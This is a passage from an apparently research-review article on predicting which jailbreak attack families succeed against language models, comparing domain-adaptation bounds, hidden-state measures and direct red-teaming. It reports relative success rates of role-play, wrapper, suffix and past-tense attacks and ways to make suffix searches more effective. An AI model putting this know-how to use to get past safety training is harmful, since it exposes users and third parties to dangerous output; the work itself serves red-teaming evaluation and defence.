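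*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) covers seven tasks and more than 14,000 shifts, and separates two kinds of performance drop. Suppose a model scores 90 on the domain it was trained on and 75 on a new domain, where a model trained on the new domain scores 80. The source drop is 90 − 75 = 15 and the target drop is 80 − 75 = 5. The other 10 points of the source drop arise because the new domain is harder for any model.

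The next table gives average rank correlations for models fine-tuned on one domain. "Distance" is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between word frequencies, and "difficulty" is the gap between the two models' scores on their own domains (10 in the example).

| Task | Average drop | Distance and source drop | Distance and target drop | Difficulty and source drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment towards one aspect of a product | 22.99 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
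| Overall sentiment | 3.45 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Logical inference | 2.72 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Title generation | 1.24 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Summarisation | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Question answering | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Question generation | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.98 |

Distance predicted the source drop fairly well on the two sentiment tasks, which had the largest average drops, and hardly at all on the other five. This is mildly encouraging for jailbreaks, since a successful attack causes a very large drop. But on most tasks, difficulty predicted the source drop far better than distance did. This applies to a red-teamer who ranks attack families by error, because the model's source error is the same for every family, so ranking by source drop gives the same order. In a domain adaptation bound, the difficulty of the target is part of λ, not the divergence.

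Calderon and colleagues also tested large language models given only four worked examples from the source domain, and found that the correlation between distance and source drop never exceeded 0.20. They suggest that a few examples make a model depend less on the source domain than fine-tuning does, because the examples don't change its weights. Safety training changes the weights, so the fine-tuned models are the closer comparison. Even this comparison is imperfect, because they chose naturally occurring shifts and left out test sets designed to make models fail.

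### A bound for suffix attacks

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*. They derived a bound with jailbreaks in mind, then tested its prediction on language models. The bound concerns adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to refuse the resulting prompts. It grows with √*M*_test / *M*_train, where *M*_train is the length of the suffixes used in training and *M*_test is the length an attacker uses later.

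The proof is about a single layer of linear attention, a much simpler system than a chatbot. Linear attention is a simplified version of the mechanism that lets a language model relate tokens to each other. The system's input is a list of *N* worked examples followed by a new vector *x*. Each example pairs a vector with a number *y*, which is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and the weights change from one list to the next. The system has to infer the pattern from the examples and predict *y* for the new *x*.

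The attacker appends *M* examples and shifts the vector in each by up to a distance ε to make the prediction as wrong as possible. The added examples stand for the suffix, and the limit on each shift stands for the jailbreaker's limited token vocabulary. The analogy is imperfect because this attacker wants any wrong answer, while a jailbreaker wants a particular harmful one.

Fu and colleagues worked out what the system learns when it trains against *M*_train altered examples. (They replaced the training loss with an upper limit on it, which they could analyse exactly.) They then bounded the squared error when an attacker alters *M*_test examples. Let *d* be the number of entries in each vector. If neither suffix is much longer than the original list and ε grows in proportion to √*d*, the error is at most of the order of

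*d* + *d*²/*N* + *N*² × *M*_test² / *M*_train⁴.

The last term contains the fourth power of √*M*_test / *M*_train, which is *M*_test² / *M*_train⁴. If an attacker makes the suffix four times as long, the numerator becomes 16 times as large, and doubling *M*_train cancels the increase. Training suffixes therefore need to grow only with the square root of the attack suffix's length.

To test this, Fu and colleagues trained five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG, an attack that searches for optimised suffixes, using suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. They then attacked the models with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. The six training lengths and eight attack lengths gave 48 combinations for each model and attack.

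When GCG was also the test attack, the ratio's correlation with the success rate was above 0.7 on all five models. The correlation was less consistent for suffix attacks that the models had not trained against. On Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.87 for GCG, 0.72 for GCQ and 0.58 for BEAST. On Llama-3-8B, it was 0.76 for GCG, about zero for GCQ and 0.26 for BEAST. Two other suffix attacks showed little or no correlation on most models. Fu and colleagues attribute this to training having cut those attacks' success almost to zero.

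The high correlations support the theory, but they combine the effects of training and attack length. A red-teamer usually has one model, so *M*_train is fixed and the ratio ranks attacks only by suffix length. The pooled correlations do not show how well that ranking predicts success, because some or most of the fit could come from differences in training.

The ratio is also the same for any two suffix attacks of equal length, even if their success rates differ widely, and it is undefined for role-play and persuasion. Yet suffix training affected other families of attack, by very different amounts. On Vicuna-7B, training with 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of nested fiction from 76% to 0%, and that of PAIR, in which an attacker model keeps rewriting the prompt, from 84% to 42%. Training with 50-token suffixes left PAIR at 55%. The bound orders attacks within one family, so it could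 not have been used to predict this difference between families.

### Why an existence proof cannot rank attacks

Another theoretical result covers jailbreaks of every kind but does not rank them. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) split a prompt into a concept (the information requested) and a query (the wording around it). The attacker can change only the query, so rewording cannot make a harmful request harmless, as in the domain adaptation set-up.

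For a given harmful concept, a model assigns probabilities to *n* possible answers. A prompt counts as a jailbreak if the harmful answers have a total probability of at least *p*, and the attacker can shift the list of probabilities by a distance of at most ε. Su and colleagues prove that the attacker can find a jailbreak with probability at least

1 − γ × [1 − Φ(*a* + ε√(*n* − 1))].

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *a* rises with the number of harmful answers. The factor γ measures how strongly training concentrates models in the safe region beyond the attacker's reach, compared with spreading them evenly over all possible lists of probabilities. The guarantee applies to a model drawn at random from those training might produce.

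Suppose there are 101 possible answers, 11 of them harmful, and *p* is 0.1, so *a* is about 0. With γ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a lower limit of 1 − 2 × (1 − 0.84), or about 0.68. Doubling ε raises this to about 0.95. But if stronger safety training raises γ to 10, the lower limit for ε = 0.1 is −0.59, which guarantees nothing because it is below zero.

Of the quantities here, only ε, which measures how far an attack moves the model's answers, could distinguish attack families. A tester would have to run the attack to find it. The theorem also assumes the attacker uses the best query available, whereas ranking families requires the average success of their prompts.

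### Success rates across families

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* directly measures how often each family of attacks succeeds, but not how far the attacks are from the training data. It covers 11 attacks on eight open-weight models, built from 264 harmful requests. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and wrappers, which put the request into a structured format, did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encodings, character tricks, direct overrides and text perturbations were all between 12.0% and 14.9%. These attacks added very little, since the unmodified requests produced unsafe responses 11.1% of the time.

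By most measures of wording, including Jensen-Shannon divergence, an encoded request is farther from ordinary text than a role-play scene in plain English. Ranking attacks by such a distance would therefore put encodings first, but they were among the least successful.

Reversing the ranking would not predict which attacks succeed either. Direct overrides, which try to cancel the model's instructions, can also be written in ordinary English, but they did no better than encodings. In the benchmark's interpretation, attacks succeed more often when they present the request as legitimate or provide a structured format for the answer than when they change the request's surface form.

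The categories are based on few attacks, and MLCommons keeps the prompts secret, so outsiders can't compute the distances. MLCommons also chose each attack's settings based on how well they worked on three development models. Maple and colleagues object to comparing attacks at a single setting each, because the ranking can depend on the settings chosen.

The judge's errors also make these results uncertain. On 859 hand-labelled responses, it wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones and missed 16.4% of the harmful ones. If those error rates held throughout the benchmark, every measured rate would be at least 37.9%, but all the rates above are lower. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe responses on the benchmark than on the labelled set, so testers cannot use the published error rates to correct the results. Some of the gap between role-play and encodings could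 come from the judge flagging fictional answers more readily than decoded ones.

### Attacks that the model cannot read

MLCommons suggests that the low rates for encodings may reflect a capability threshold. A model too weak to decode a prompt gives a harmless answer because it has missed the request. A stronger model understands the request and is likely to comply, unless its safety training included that kind of encoding. This would explain why encoded requests worked far better on GPT-4 than on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

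Such a threshold can make attack success rise and then fall with distance. Suppose distance *t* runs from 0 to 1, and a model that understands a prompt complies with probability *t*, because safety training covers distant prompts less well. If a weaker model understands a prompt with probability 1 − *t*, the attack succeeds with probability *t*(1 − *t*). If a stronger model understands it with probability 1 − *t*², the attack succeeds with probability *t*(1 − *t*²).

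| Distance | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success against the weaker model | 9% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 9% |
| Success against the stronger model | 10% | 27% | 38% | 36% | 17% |

Distance completely determines success in this example, yet the rank correlation between the two is 0 for the weaker model and only 0.3 for the stronger one. A low correlation across attack families therefore does not prove that distance is irrelevant, and testers should plot the results as well as correlate them. But any bound that always rises with distance will put the families beyond the peak in the wrong order, because success falls there as distance grows.

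The shape of the curve also depends on what counts as success. A model that misunderstands a prompt may give a useless answer instead of refusing, so distance might predict non-refusal well but fail to predict harmful help. This is likely for translation into low-resource languages, which one of Nguyen and colleagues' two judging methods ranked first and the other ranked last.

If the threshold explains the MLCommons results, encodings should do relatively better against more capable models. The published figures cannot confirm this, because MLCommons withheld each model's results by attack type. Jailbreaks raised the unsafe-response rate by about 21 percentage points on the three smaller models but lowered it on three of the five larger ones. Those three models may have failed to read some prompts, or the judge may have failed to read some answers.

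The models may also have recognised the jailbreaks. MLCommons notes that developers can train a model to refuse anything that resembles a known attack, even when the request inside is harmless. An unusual wrapping makes an attack easier for such a model to catch, so attacks could succeed less often the further they are from the training data, even though the model understands every prompt.

### Natural prompts just outside the training data

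Safety training can also fail at very short distances from the training data. In *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, Long, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested language games, which rewrite text by a rule but keep it fluent and its meaning recoverable. They found that defences trained on one form failed against even minimal variations of it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion similarly found that a small change of wording, into the past tense, defeated GPT-4o.

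In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that past-tense and translated requests succeed because they are natural inputs that lie just outside the training distribution. Standard adversarial training protects a model only in a small region around each training prompt, so a modest set of prompts leaves much of natural language uncovered. Hu and colleagues propose using a second language model to generate varied prompts that could plausibly lead to a given harmful response, and training the first model to refuse them.

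They support this with a familiar kind of bound. If the loss never exceeds *M* in size, the loss on real prompts differs from the loss on generated prompts by at most 2*M*ε, where ε is the average total variation distance (on a scale from 0 to 1) between the real prompts behind a harmful response and the generated ones. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is vacuous once ε reaches 0.5. Nobody can reliably estimate total variation from finite samples of text. The bound also covers the prompt population as a whole, so it gives no separate value for each attack family.

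The experiments are more informative. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B trained in four different ways. "Perturbation" means adding worst-case noise to the numerical form of the training prompts. The last column counts a request as broken if any of five attacks succeeded.

| Training | Random alterations of the prompt | Generated natural prompts | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
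| Original model | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Perturbation only | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Generated prompts only | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Both | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Each kind of training closed one gap but left the other mostly open. This is hard to explain with a single distance from the training data, because how well a model is protected can also depend on direction.

Coverage did matter. Raising the number of generated training prompts per harmful request from one to 16 increased the share of generated attacks the model resisted from 46% to 78%. But the kind of prompt mattered as much as the number. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each request, then trained one model on the 16 most effective attacks and another on the 16 least effective. With compliance on harmless requests held equal, the first model resisted 78% of generated attacks and the second resisted 39%. Even the model trained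 on a single effective prompt per request, at 46%, resisted more attacks than the one trained on 16 ineffective prompts. Adding variety helps most when the new prompts are ones the model tends to comply with.

The test attacks in that column came from the same method as the training prompts, so the results partly measure performance on a familiar distribution. The five attacks also did not include past-tense or translated requests, the examples that motivated the work. The training also reduced compliance with harmless requests that can sound harmful, from a score of 66% for the original Llama-3-8B to 46% after both kinds of training.

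### Where successful prompts land

If direction matters, it may show up in a model's hidden states. Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, took the final hidden state of 100 plainly harmful and 100 plainly harmless requests and reduced each to its two main dimensions of variation. They then measured how far each jailbreak had moved along the line from the centre of the harmful group to the centre of the harmless group. The table gives the remaining distance to the harmless centre, so a smaller number means the model represents the prompt more like a harmless one.

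| Prompts | Llama-2-7B, failed | Llama-2-7B, succeeded | Llama-3-8B, failed | Llama-3-8B, succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes (GCG) | 72.6 | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.4 |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 74.9 | 46.1 | 44.7 | 35.1 |
| Rewriting by an attacker model (PAIR) | 37.5 | 28.9 | 29.3 | 27.2 |

The original harmful requests were at 85.0 on Llama-2-7B and 54.4 on Llama-3-8B. On both models and on Llama-2-13B, the successful prompts within each attack had moved farther towards the harmless group than the failed ones. On Gemma-7B, PAIR's failed prompts had moved farther than its successful ones. Lin and colleagues point out that Gemma-7B barely separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so movement along the line means less there.

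The pattern is much less consistent between attacks. On all three Llama models, the failed PAIR prompts were closer to the harmless centre than the successful GCG prompts, so no single cut-off on this line separates successes from failures across attack families. One likely reason is that PAIR rewrites the whole request. Some rewritten prompts may look harmless because the rewriting removed the harm, and Lin and colleagues count an unrelated answer as a failure.

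Changing the goal of the GCG search to push prompts in this direction raised its success rate against Llama-2-13B from 26% to 62%. Movement in this direction therefore seems to help cause compliance, not just correlate with it.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, came closer to testing whether such movement predicts how jailbreak families rank by success. They applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests on four models. They found a harmfulness direction by comparing the hidden states of harmful requests with those of harmless rewrites. Effective jailbreaks reduced a prompt's similarity to this direction on most of the models, but the size of the reduction had no clear relationship with how often a type succeeded.

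This is the most relevant negative result, and a narrow range of success rates does not explain it. Success on Vicuna-13B ranged from 26% to 97% among the types that Ball and colleagues selected as effective. But they measured the reduction only on jailbreaks that had worked. A weak type's successful prompts may show about the same reduction as a strong type's, while the weak type's failed prompts, which the comparison left out, may show little. Averaging the reduction over all of a type's prompts could still give a better ranking.

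Another experiment by Ball and colleagues suggests that different types of jailbreak share a mechanism. For each type, they averaged the change in hidden states that the jailbreak caused. These average changes pointed in broadly similar directions, even for types with nothing obvious in common. They then took successful attacks of the same type and of other types, and subtracted one type's average change from the hidden states. On average, no more than 14% of the attacks still worked, compared with 57% to 71% after they subtracted a random change of the same size. The shared component evidently affects whether the model complies, though the experiment does not establish that it represents harmfulness.

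Another approach measures distance between models. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) maps models by their responses to 70 probe prompts and finds that attack success changes fairly smoothly across the map. The map appears to reflect a model's general caution more than its weakness to a particular category of harm. It may help identify vulnerable models, but it does not rank attack families by how well they work against any one model.

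### Raw distance or movement towards compliance

The evidence suggests that movement towards compliance predicts successful attacks better than raw distance does. Suppose template A moves a request's hidden state by 10 units, with only 2 along the direction that affects refusal. Template B moves it by 5 units, with 4 along that direction. Raw distance ranks A first, but B is more dangerous if the direction has been identified correctly and the model interprets both prompts correctly. A domain classifier would detect A's other changes just as readily, whereas those changes would not affect the refusal-score critic.

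Support for that preference is strong within a single attack but weak between attack families. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that movement can help identify which GCG prompts will work, but their PAIR results and Ball and colleagues' comparison give little reason to trust it for ranking GCG against PAIR. Comparisons between families can mislead if the model doesn't understand the prompt or if the rewording has made the request harmless.

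Before computing any distance, a tester can have a person confirm that each reworded request is still harmful, and can ask the model to decode or restate harmless requests in the same wrapping to check that it understands them. Attack families that fail either check need a separate prediction, because a large movement towards the harmless group may then be a sign that the attack will fail.

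## Comparing bounds with red-teaming for ranking attack families

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether a domain adaptation bound ranks attack families in the same order as red-teaming does. Related work uses similar mathematics for other purposes. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error of a safety judge on the outputs of one fixed model, and *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) uses a PAC-Bayesian bound to justify a training method.

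*Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024) comes closer by plotting attack success against similarity. The researchers generated new questions from harmful ones and used embeddings to measure each one's similarity to its original. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied less often as similarity rose, though the attack success rate was still close to 80% at a similarity of 0.7. But the plot cannot rank attack families, because it measures similarity to the original question rather than to the safety training data, and all the prompts came from one method.

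### A fair test

Computing a bound involves many choices, such as the layer, the hypothesis class and the type of classifier. A tester who tries dozens of combinations on ten attack families and reports the best one has fitted the bound to those families. To avoid this, the tester can make every choice on one group of families, then rank the remaining families without changing the procedure. Similar families, such as two role-play templates, should stay in the same group.

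The reference ranking needs a large red-teaming sample of requests that none of the competing methods has used. Otherwise the tester would score a small red-teaming sample partly against itself.

Rank correlation, the obvious score, is very noisy when there are few families. With ten families, two unrelated rankings have a 5% chance of a correlation beyond about ±0.65. With 91 attack templates, the 5% threshold is about ±0.21.

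Rank correlation also ignores the size of a mistake. Suppose families A, B and C succeed 60%, 10% and 8% of the time. The predicted orders B, A, C and A, C, B both have a rank correlation of 0.5 with the truth. But a red-teamer who starts with the family ranked first loses 50 percentage points of success rate with the first order and none with the second. The test should report this loss, which is the success rate of the best family minus that of the family the method put first.

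Each method should have the same budget. Nguyen and colleagues recommend matching the number of responses, but note that the amount of computation can still differ because some attacks also use auxiliary models or calculate gradients. Money or computing time is a better unit for the budget, which should cover the attack prompts, hidden states, judging and any manual labelling.

The budget also has to cover enough configurations of each attack. Maple and colleagues measure how misleading a test of one configuration can be by subtracting the average success rate from the best and dividing the difference by the best. The result is 0 if every configuration works equally well and close to 1 if only one works well. When it is high, testing a single configuration could place the family almost anywhere in the ranking.

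*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* notes that the most effective kinds of attack depend on the systems tested, so the test needs to cover several models. For each model, it should compare the bound's ranking with a random order, an order by prompt length, a ranking copied from models already tested, and a ranking from a small direct test.

### How much 50 prompts can tell a tester

The small direct test is hard to beat. Suppose a tester sends *n* prompts from each of two families and judges one response to each. If the true success rates are *p* and *q*, the difference between the measured rates has a standard error of

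√[(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*))/*n*].

For rates of 35% and 15% and 50 prompts per family, the standard error of the difference is √[(0.2275 + 0.1275)/50] ≈ 0.084. The true difference of 0.20 is about 2.4 standard errors, so the tester ranks the two families correctly about 99% of the time. For rates of 25% and 15%, the difference is about 1.26 standard errors, and the ranking is correct about 90% of the time. The table counts a tie as half right.

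| True success rates | 5 prompts per family | 50 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% and 15% | 76% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 25% and 15% | 65% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 20% and 15% | 58% | 75% | 95% |

Red-teaming ten attack families with 50 prompts each requires 500 responses. If one family succeeds 35% of the time and the other nine each succeed 15% of the time, the chance that any of the nine has a higher measured success rate than the first is at most about 8%.

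Using the same 50 requests in every family improves these odds, because a difficult request then lowers all the rates together. If outcomes in two families correlate at 0.3, the 90% in the table rises to 93%. An imperfect judge makes the odds worse. If it recognises 90% of real successes but labels 10% of failures as successes, a ten-point difference shrinks to eight points and the 90% falls to 82%.

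Sampling and judging responses can take very little compute. Chang and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of 6,226 prompts from each of their 1-billion-parameter models. Generating and judging those responses took an average of 1.87 GPU hours per model. At that rate, 500 responses would take about 27 seconds. Larger models need much more compute, and checking the judge by hand adds further work. Even then, a bound is worthwhile only if it saves more effort than it takes to compute.

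### What each method needs to know

Domain adaptation theory was developed for problems where labels are scarce, but the correct label for a harmful request is known in advance. The unknown is the model's decision, and finding it requires one response and one judgement per prompt. A bound that needs this decision for every attack prompt, as the original form of DIS² does, therefore saves no work compared with red-teaming.

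Other bounds don't use the model's decisions on attacks, but computing them still requires some of the same work as red-teaming. The tester has to obtain the attack prompts and, to read hidden states, run the model over each one, which is also the first step in generating a response. The tester skips only the rest of the generation and the judging.

| Method | Access to the model under test | Its responses to attacks | Other information |
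|---|---|---|---|
| Distance based on wording | None | None | Attack prompts and safety data |
| Distance or critic based on hidden states | Weights | None | Attack prompts and safety data |
| Ranking copied from other models | None | None | Red-teaming results for those models |
| Direct test | Ability to send prompts | One per prompt | Attack prompts and a judge |

An outsider testing a closed model can run the attacks but cannot compute distances in its hidden states. A developer, who has the weights and the safety data, can do both. The best remaining argument for a distance based on wording is that it can be computed without a model, but its main weakness is that it therefore doesn't depend on the model being attacked.

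### Models with the same training and different weaknesses

Chang and colleagues' 150 models are the best evidence of how much a method can predict without examining the model, because they all had the same safety data. Of the 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 1,212 combine one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 templates. The correlations in the table are corrected for sampling noise.

| What the two models share, besides safety data | Correlation across prompts | Rank correlation across templates | Leads of 10 to 20 points that reverse |
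|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.980 | 2.2% |
| The same pretraining data, in separate runs | 0.811 | 0.741 | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.713 | 26.6% |

A lead of 10 to 20 percentage points reverses if the template that is ahead on the first model is behind on the second. Even leads of more than 20 points reversed 8.9% of the time between separate runs on the same data. Changing the pretraining data as well made little further difference to the order of attacks.

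The data mattered more for how often a model failed overall. After correcting for judge errors, Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in average non-refusal rates to the data recipe, with an uncertainty range of 12% to 70%.

The study's largest models had 1 billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot. The difference between sharing a run and sharing only its data also appeared at 150 million and 300 million parameters, but it may not persist at much larger sizes. All the models came from just one collection of pretraining runs and one post-training method.

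The judge measured whether models refused, not whether they gave harmful help, and it missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, but a hand audit lowered the estimate to 27.8%. To check whether the main result was an artifact of the judge, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models. With their labels, the correlation between models from the same run was still 0.156 higher than between models from separate runs, compared with a gap of 0.203 with the judge's labels.

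### A ceiling on distances computed from prompts

A distance based on wording would give the same ranking for all 150 models, because the attack prompts and safety data were the same. The template correlations therefore limit how well any such distance could match the models' rankings. To derive the limit, we can rescale each model's template ranks to have a mean of zero and a length of 1, giving *y*ᵢ, and rescale the ranking by distance in the same way, giving *x*. The rank correlation between the distance and model *i* is the dot product *x* · *y*ᵢ.

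1. Averaged over *M* models, this correlation equals *x* · *ȳ*, where *ȳ* is the average of the *y*ᵢ.
2. Since *x* has length 1, *x* · *ȳ* cannot exceed the length of *ȳ*.
3. The squared length of *ȳ* is the average of *y*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ over all *M*² ordered pairs, including each model paired with itself. If two different models correlate at *c* on average, this is (1 + (*M* − 1)*c*)/*M*.

The average correlation is therefore at most

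√[(1 + (*M* − 1)*c*)/*M*],

which is close to √*c* when there are many models. Over all pairs of the 150 models, *c* is about 0.716, so the ceiling is about 0.85.

That is high enough for a prompt-only distance to be useful, but to reach it, the distance would have to reproduce the average ranking of the 150 models, which it isn't designed to do. On ordinary language tasks, distances usually correlated with performance drops at 0.5 or less.

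Red-teaming results from other models can approach the same ceiling more directly. If any two models' rankings of attack families correlate at 0.713, the average of three models' rankings correlates with a new model's at 0.79, and the average of ten at 0.83.

A direct test can exceed the ceiling because it measures the model being tested. Chang and colleagues report how reliable each model's template ranking was with 20 responses per prompt, and a standard formula estimates the reliability for smaller samples. With four responses per prompt, or about 53 per template, the measured ranking should have a correlation of 0.82 to 0.98 with the model's noise-free ranking, depending on the model.

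Picking the best template has a similar limit. Suppose template *t* measures best in a share *s*ₜ of a large number of pretraining runs. Two random runs then agree on the best template with probability Σ*s*ₜ², and no single share can exceed the square root of that sum. Separate runs on the same data agreed in 27% of pairs, so a method that always names the same template can be right for at most √0.27, or 52%, of such runs. Some of the disagreement is sampling noise, so the limit for the true best template may be higher.

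Distances in hidden states avoid both limits because they can differ between models. It is unknown whether those differences match the differences in the models' weaknesses. In one experiment, Chang and colleagues tried to forecast each run's particular weaknesses from its base model, before any safety training, but the forecasts fell short of the thresholds the team had set in advance.

### When the safety data changes

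Another experiment by Chang and colleagues gives more support to distance as a predictor. They replaced the 110,800 safety examples used in supervised fine-tuning with the same number from other public sets, kept the number of refusals to harmful prompts equal, and repeated the safety training on the same base models. The correlation across prompts between two models from one pretraining run with different safety data was 0.558, well below the 0.811 for models from separate runs with the same safety data. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they therefore limit their main conclusion to models with the same post-training.

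Almost all of the extra disagreement was on prompts that resembled the removed data. The original safety set included WildJailbreak's training prompts, and on WildJailbreak's test prompts the correlation was only 0.390. On the human-written HarmBench templates it was 0.821, slightly higher than for separate runs with the same safety data. Chang and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the results, and it covers three base models from one data recipe. But we would expect this pattern under a distribution-shift account, because replacing the safety data should change the distance to WildJailbreak prompts the most.

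The direction of the change is harder to reconcile with such an account. Without the WildJailbreak data, the average non-refusal rate fell from 49% to 25% by the judge's labels, although the researchers expected the models to comply more often. A bound that treats more distant prompts as more dangerous would probably have made the same wrong prediction. Among other differences, the new safety data contained no refusals of harmless requests, while the original contained about 10,000. A change in distance may help predict which prompts a model will treat differently, but not whether it will refuse them more or less often.

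### Cheaper predictions from attack results

Three kinds of empirical method compete with bounds by reusing the results of earlier attacks.

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* predicts a model's overall attack success rate from a few of its responses and a library of other models' responses. It places 79 models on a map according to how they answered the same prompts, then predicts each test model's rate from its neighbours. Combining this prediction with the success rate on the sampled prompts worked better than either alone. With 50 prompts, the combination identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with a precision-recall score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.25.

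Most of the benefit came with very small samples. The combination reduced the average error by about five percentage points with five prompts and 0.3 points with 50, compared with using only the success rate on the sampled prompts. With ten or more prompts, a simpler statistical method, the Rasch model, was more accurate than the map alone. It gives each prompt a difficulty and each model a level of resistance, so it ranks individual prompts in the same order for every model.

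These methods rank models by vulnerability, so they do not compete directly with a bound that ranks attack families. They do suggest that a bound is most likely to help when each family is tested with few prompts. With five prompts per family, a direct test correctly orders two families with attack success rates of 25% and 15% only 65% of the time, so even a mediocre prediction from a bound could improve the ranking. With 50 prompts per family, the bound would probably add little.

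Attacks that transfer between models provide a different kind of evidence. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) called predicting such transfer an open research question. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied the question with 20 open models and 33 jailbreak strategies, each applied to 313 harmful requests. They measured each prompt's strength as the average judge score across ten sampled responses.

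One study compared pairs of models by taking each model's hidden states for 10,000 harmless prompts and finding every prompt's 100 nearest neighbours. It counted two models as similar if most prompts had largely the same neighbours in both. A jailbreak prompt's strength on one model was always a good guide to its success on the other when the two were highly similar, but only sometimes when similarity was low. This relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

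A tester could therefore copy the ranking of attack families from the most similar model that somebody has already attacked. Angell and colleagues did not test this, since they scored individual prompts rather than families. They also compared models at the layer that best predicted transfer, which may make similarity look like a better predictor than it would be on new models.

In a further experiment, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, while preserving its own refusals. The two models became more similar, and jailbreaks transferred better between them. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent prompts, and are not merely failures of safety training to generalise. If they are right, divergence from the safety data accounts for only part of why jailbreaks work.

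*Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) gives a simpler example of the value of past results. It generated a large pool of attack prompts and kept those that worked best on a set of development models. The selected prompts were 81.8% effective, compared with 53.1% for prompts chosen at random from the pool.

The remaining approach trains a model to rank prompts. Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, wrote 75 versions of an attack for each of 80 harmful questions and sent every version to each target model 20 times. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict which of two versions would succeed more often. On new questions, it was right for 69% to 79% of pairs, depending on the target. Accuracy was 79% to 91% for predicting which version was less likely to get a short refusal.

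These figures leave out pairs whose success rates differed by less than 20 percentage points, and chance would give 50%. All the prompts also came from one attack family, and both versions in a pair asked the same question, so the results are not evidence about ranking one family against another. With 60 training questions, the method needed 90,000 responses from each target, compared with 500 for a direct test of ten families.

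### Where a bound could still help

Before training a new model, a developer has no responses to judge but may already have the safety data and a collection of attacks. The distance between the safety data and each attack family could show which families the data don't cover. If earlier models have already been tested on those attacks, the families' average ranking across those models is probably a better guide. The distance has a clearer advantage when the attack family or the kind of safety data is new, because no such test results exist.

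Even a perfect description of a model's training can leave much of the ranking undetermined. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same code, data and random seed, but tiny differences in the GPU calculations accumulated. After safety training, the resulting models correlated at only 0.844, barely above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds.

Once pretraining is complete, the base model and the safety data together determine almost all of the outcome, as the correlation of 0.984 shows. A bound computed from the base model's hidden states might use this, although the failed forecasts are discouraging. Alternatively, the developer can run a trial round of safety training and attack the resulting model. For one of the 1-billion-parameter models, training took about 30 hours of GPU time. A large model would need far more, so an approximate prediction might be worthwhile.

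Nguyen and colleagues ran their search for an optimised suffix for 250 steps with 512 candidates at each step, or 128,000 candidates in all. A prediction made before such a search could save a lot of compute. But most bounds need a sample of finished attack prompts, and producing those takes most of the compute. Prompts optimised on an open model that takes less compute to run can be used instead, but they may differ from those a search on the target would find.

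The bound that Fu, Ding and colleagues derived for suffix attacks avoids this problem because it uses only suffix lengths. A developer can use it to choose the length of training suffixes without running the longer attacks, but it doesn't help compare different attack families.

Judging can also be the main expense, for example when a specialist has to decide whether a technical answer is dangerous. A refusal-score critic could then rank the prompts so that the specialist starts with those most likely to have succeeded. The ranking is useful even without a guarantee if it finds successful jailbreaks more often than random selection would, and the specialist's first judgements would show whether it does.

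A developer choosing safety data may want to know which attack prompts to add to the training set. The HΔH-divergence can identify an attack family that the current data do not cover, but it is a poor guide to how much data to add. If a share *a* of the new source distribution comes from the target attack family, then for any two classifiers, the gap between their disagreement rates on the source and the target is multiplied by exactly 1 − *a*, and so is the divergence. If *a* is 5%, a divergence of 2 falls only to 1.9.

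Yet when past-tense refusals made up 5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's fine-tuning data, the past-tense attack stopped working. A simpler inequality explains why so little data can be enough. The new source error includes the errors on the added prompts, so it is at least *a* times the error on the attack family. Therefore

error on the family ≤ source error / *a*.

If the family makes up 5% of the source and the model is wrong on 1% of source prompts, the model can be wrong on at most 20% of the family's prompts. Cutting the source error to 0.2% lowers that limit to 4%. The inequality contains neither a divergence nor λ, and the developer can use it to decide how large a share of the source each family needs. It applies only to prompts from the same distribution as the added ones.

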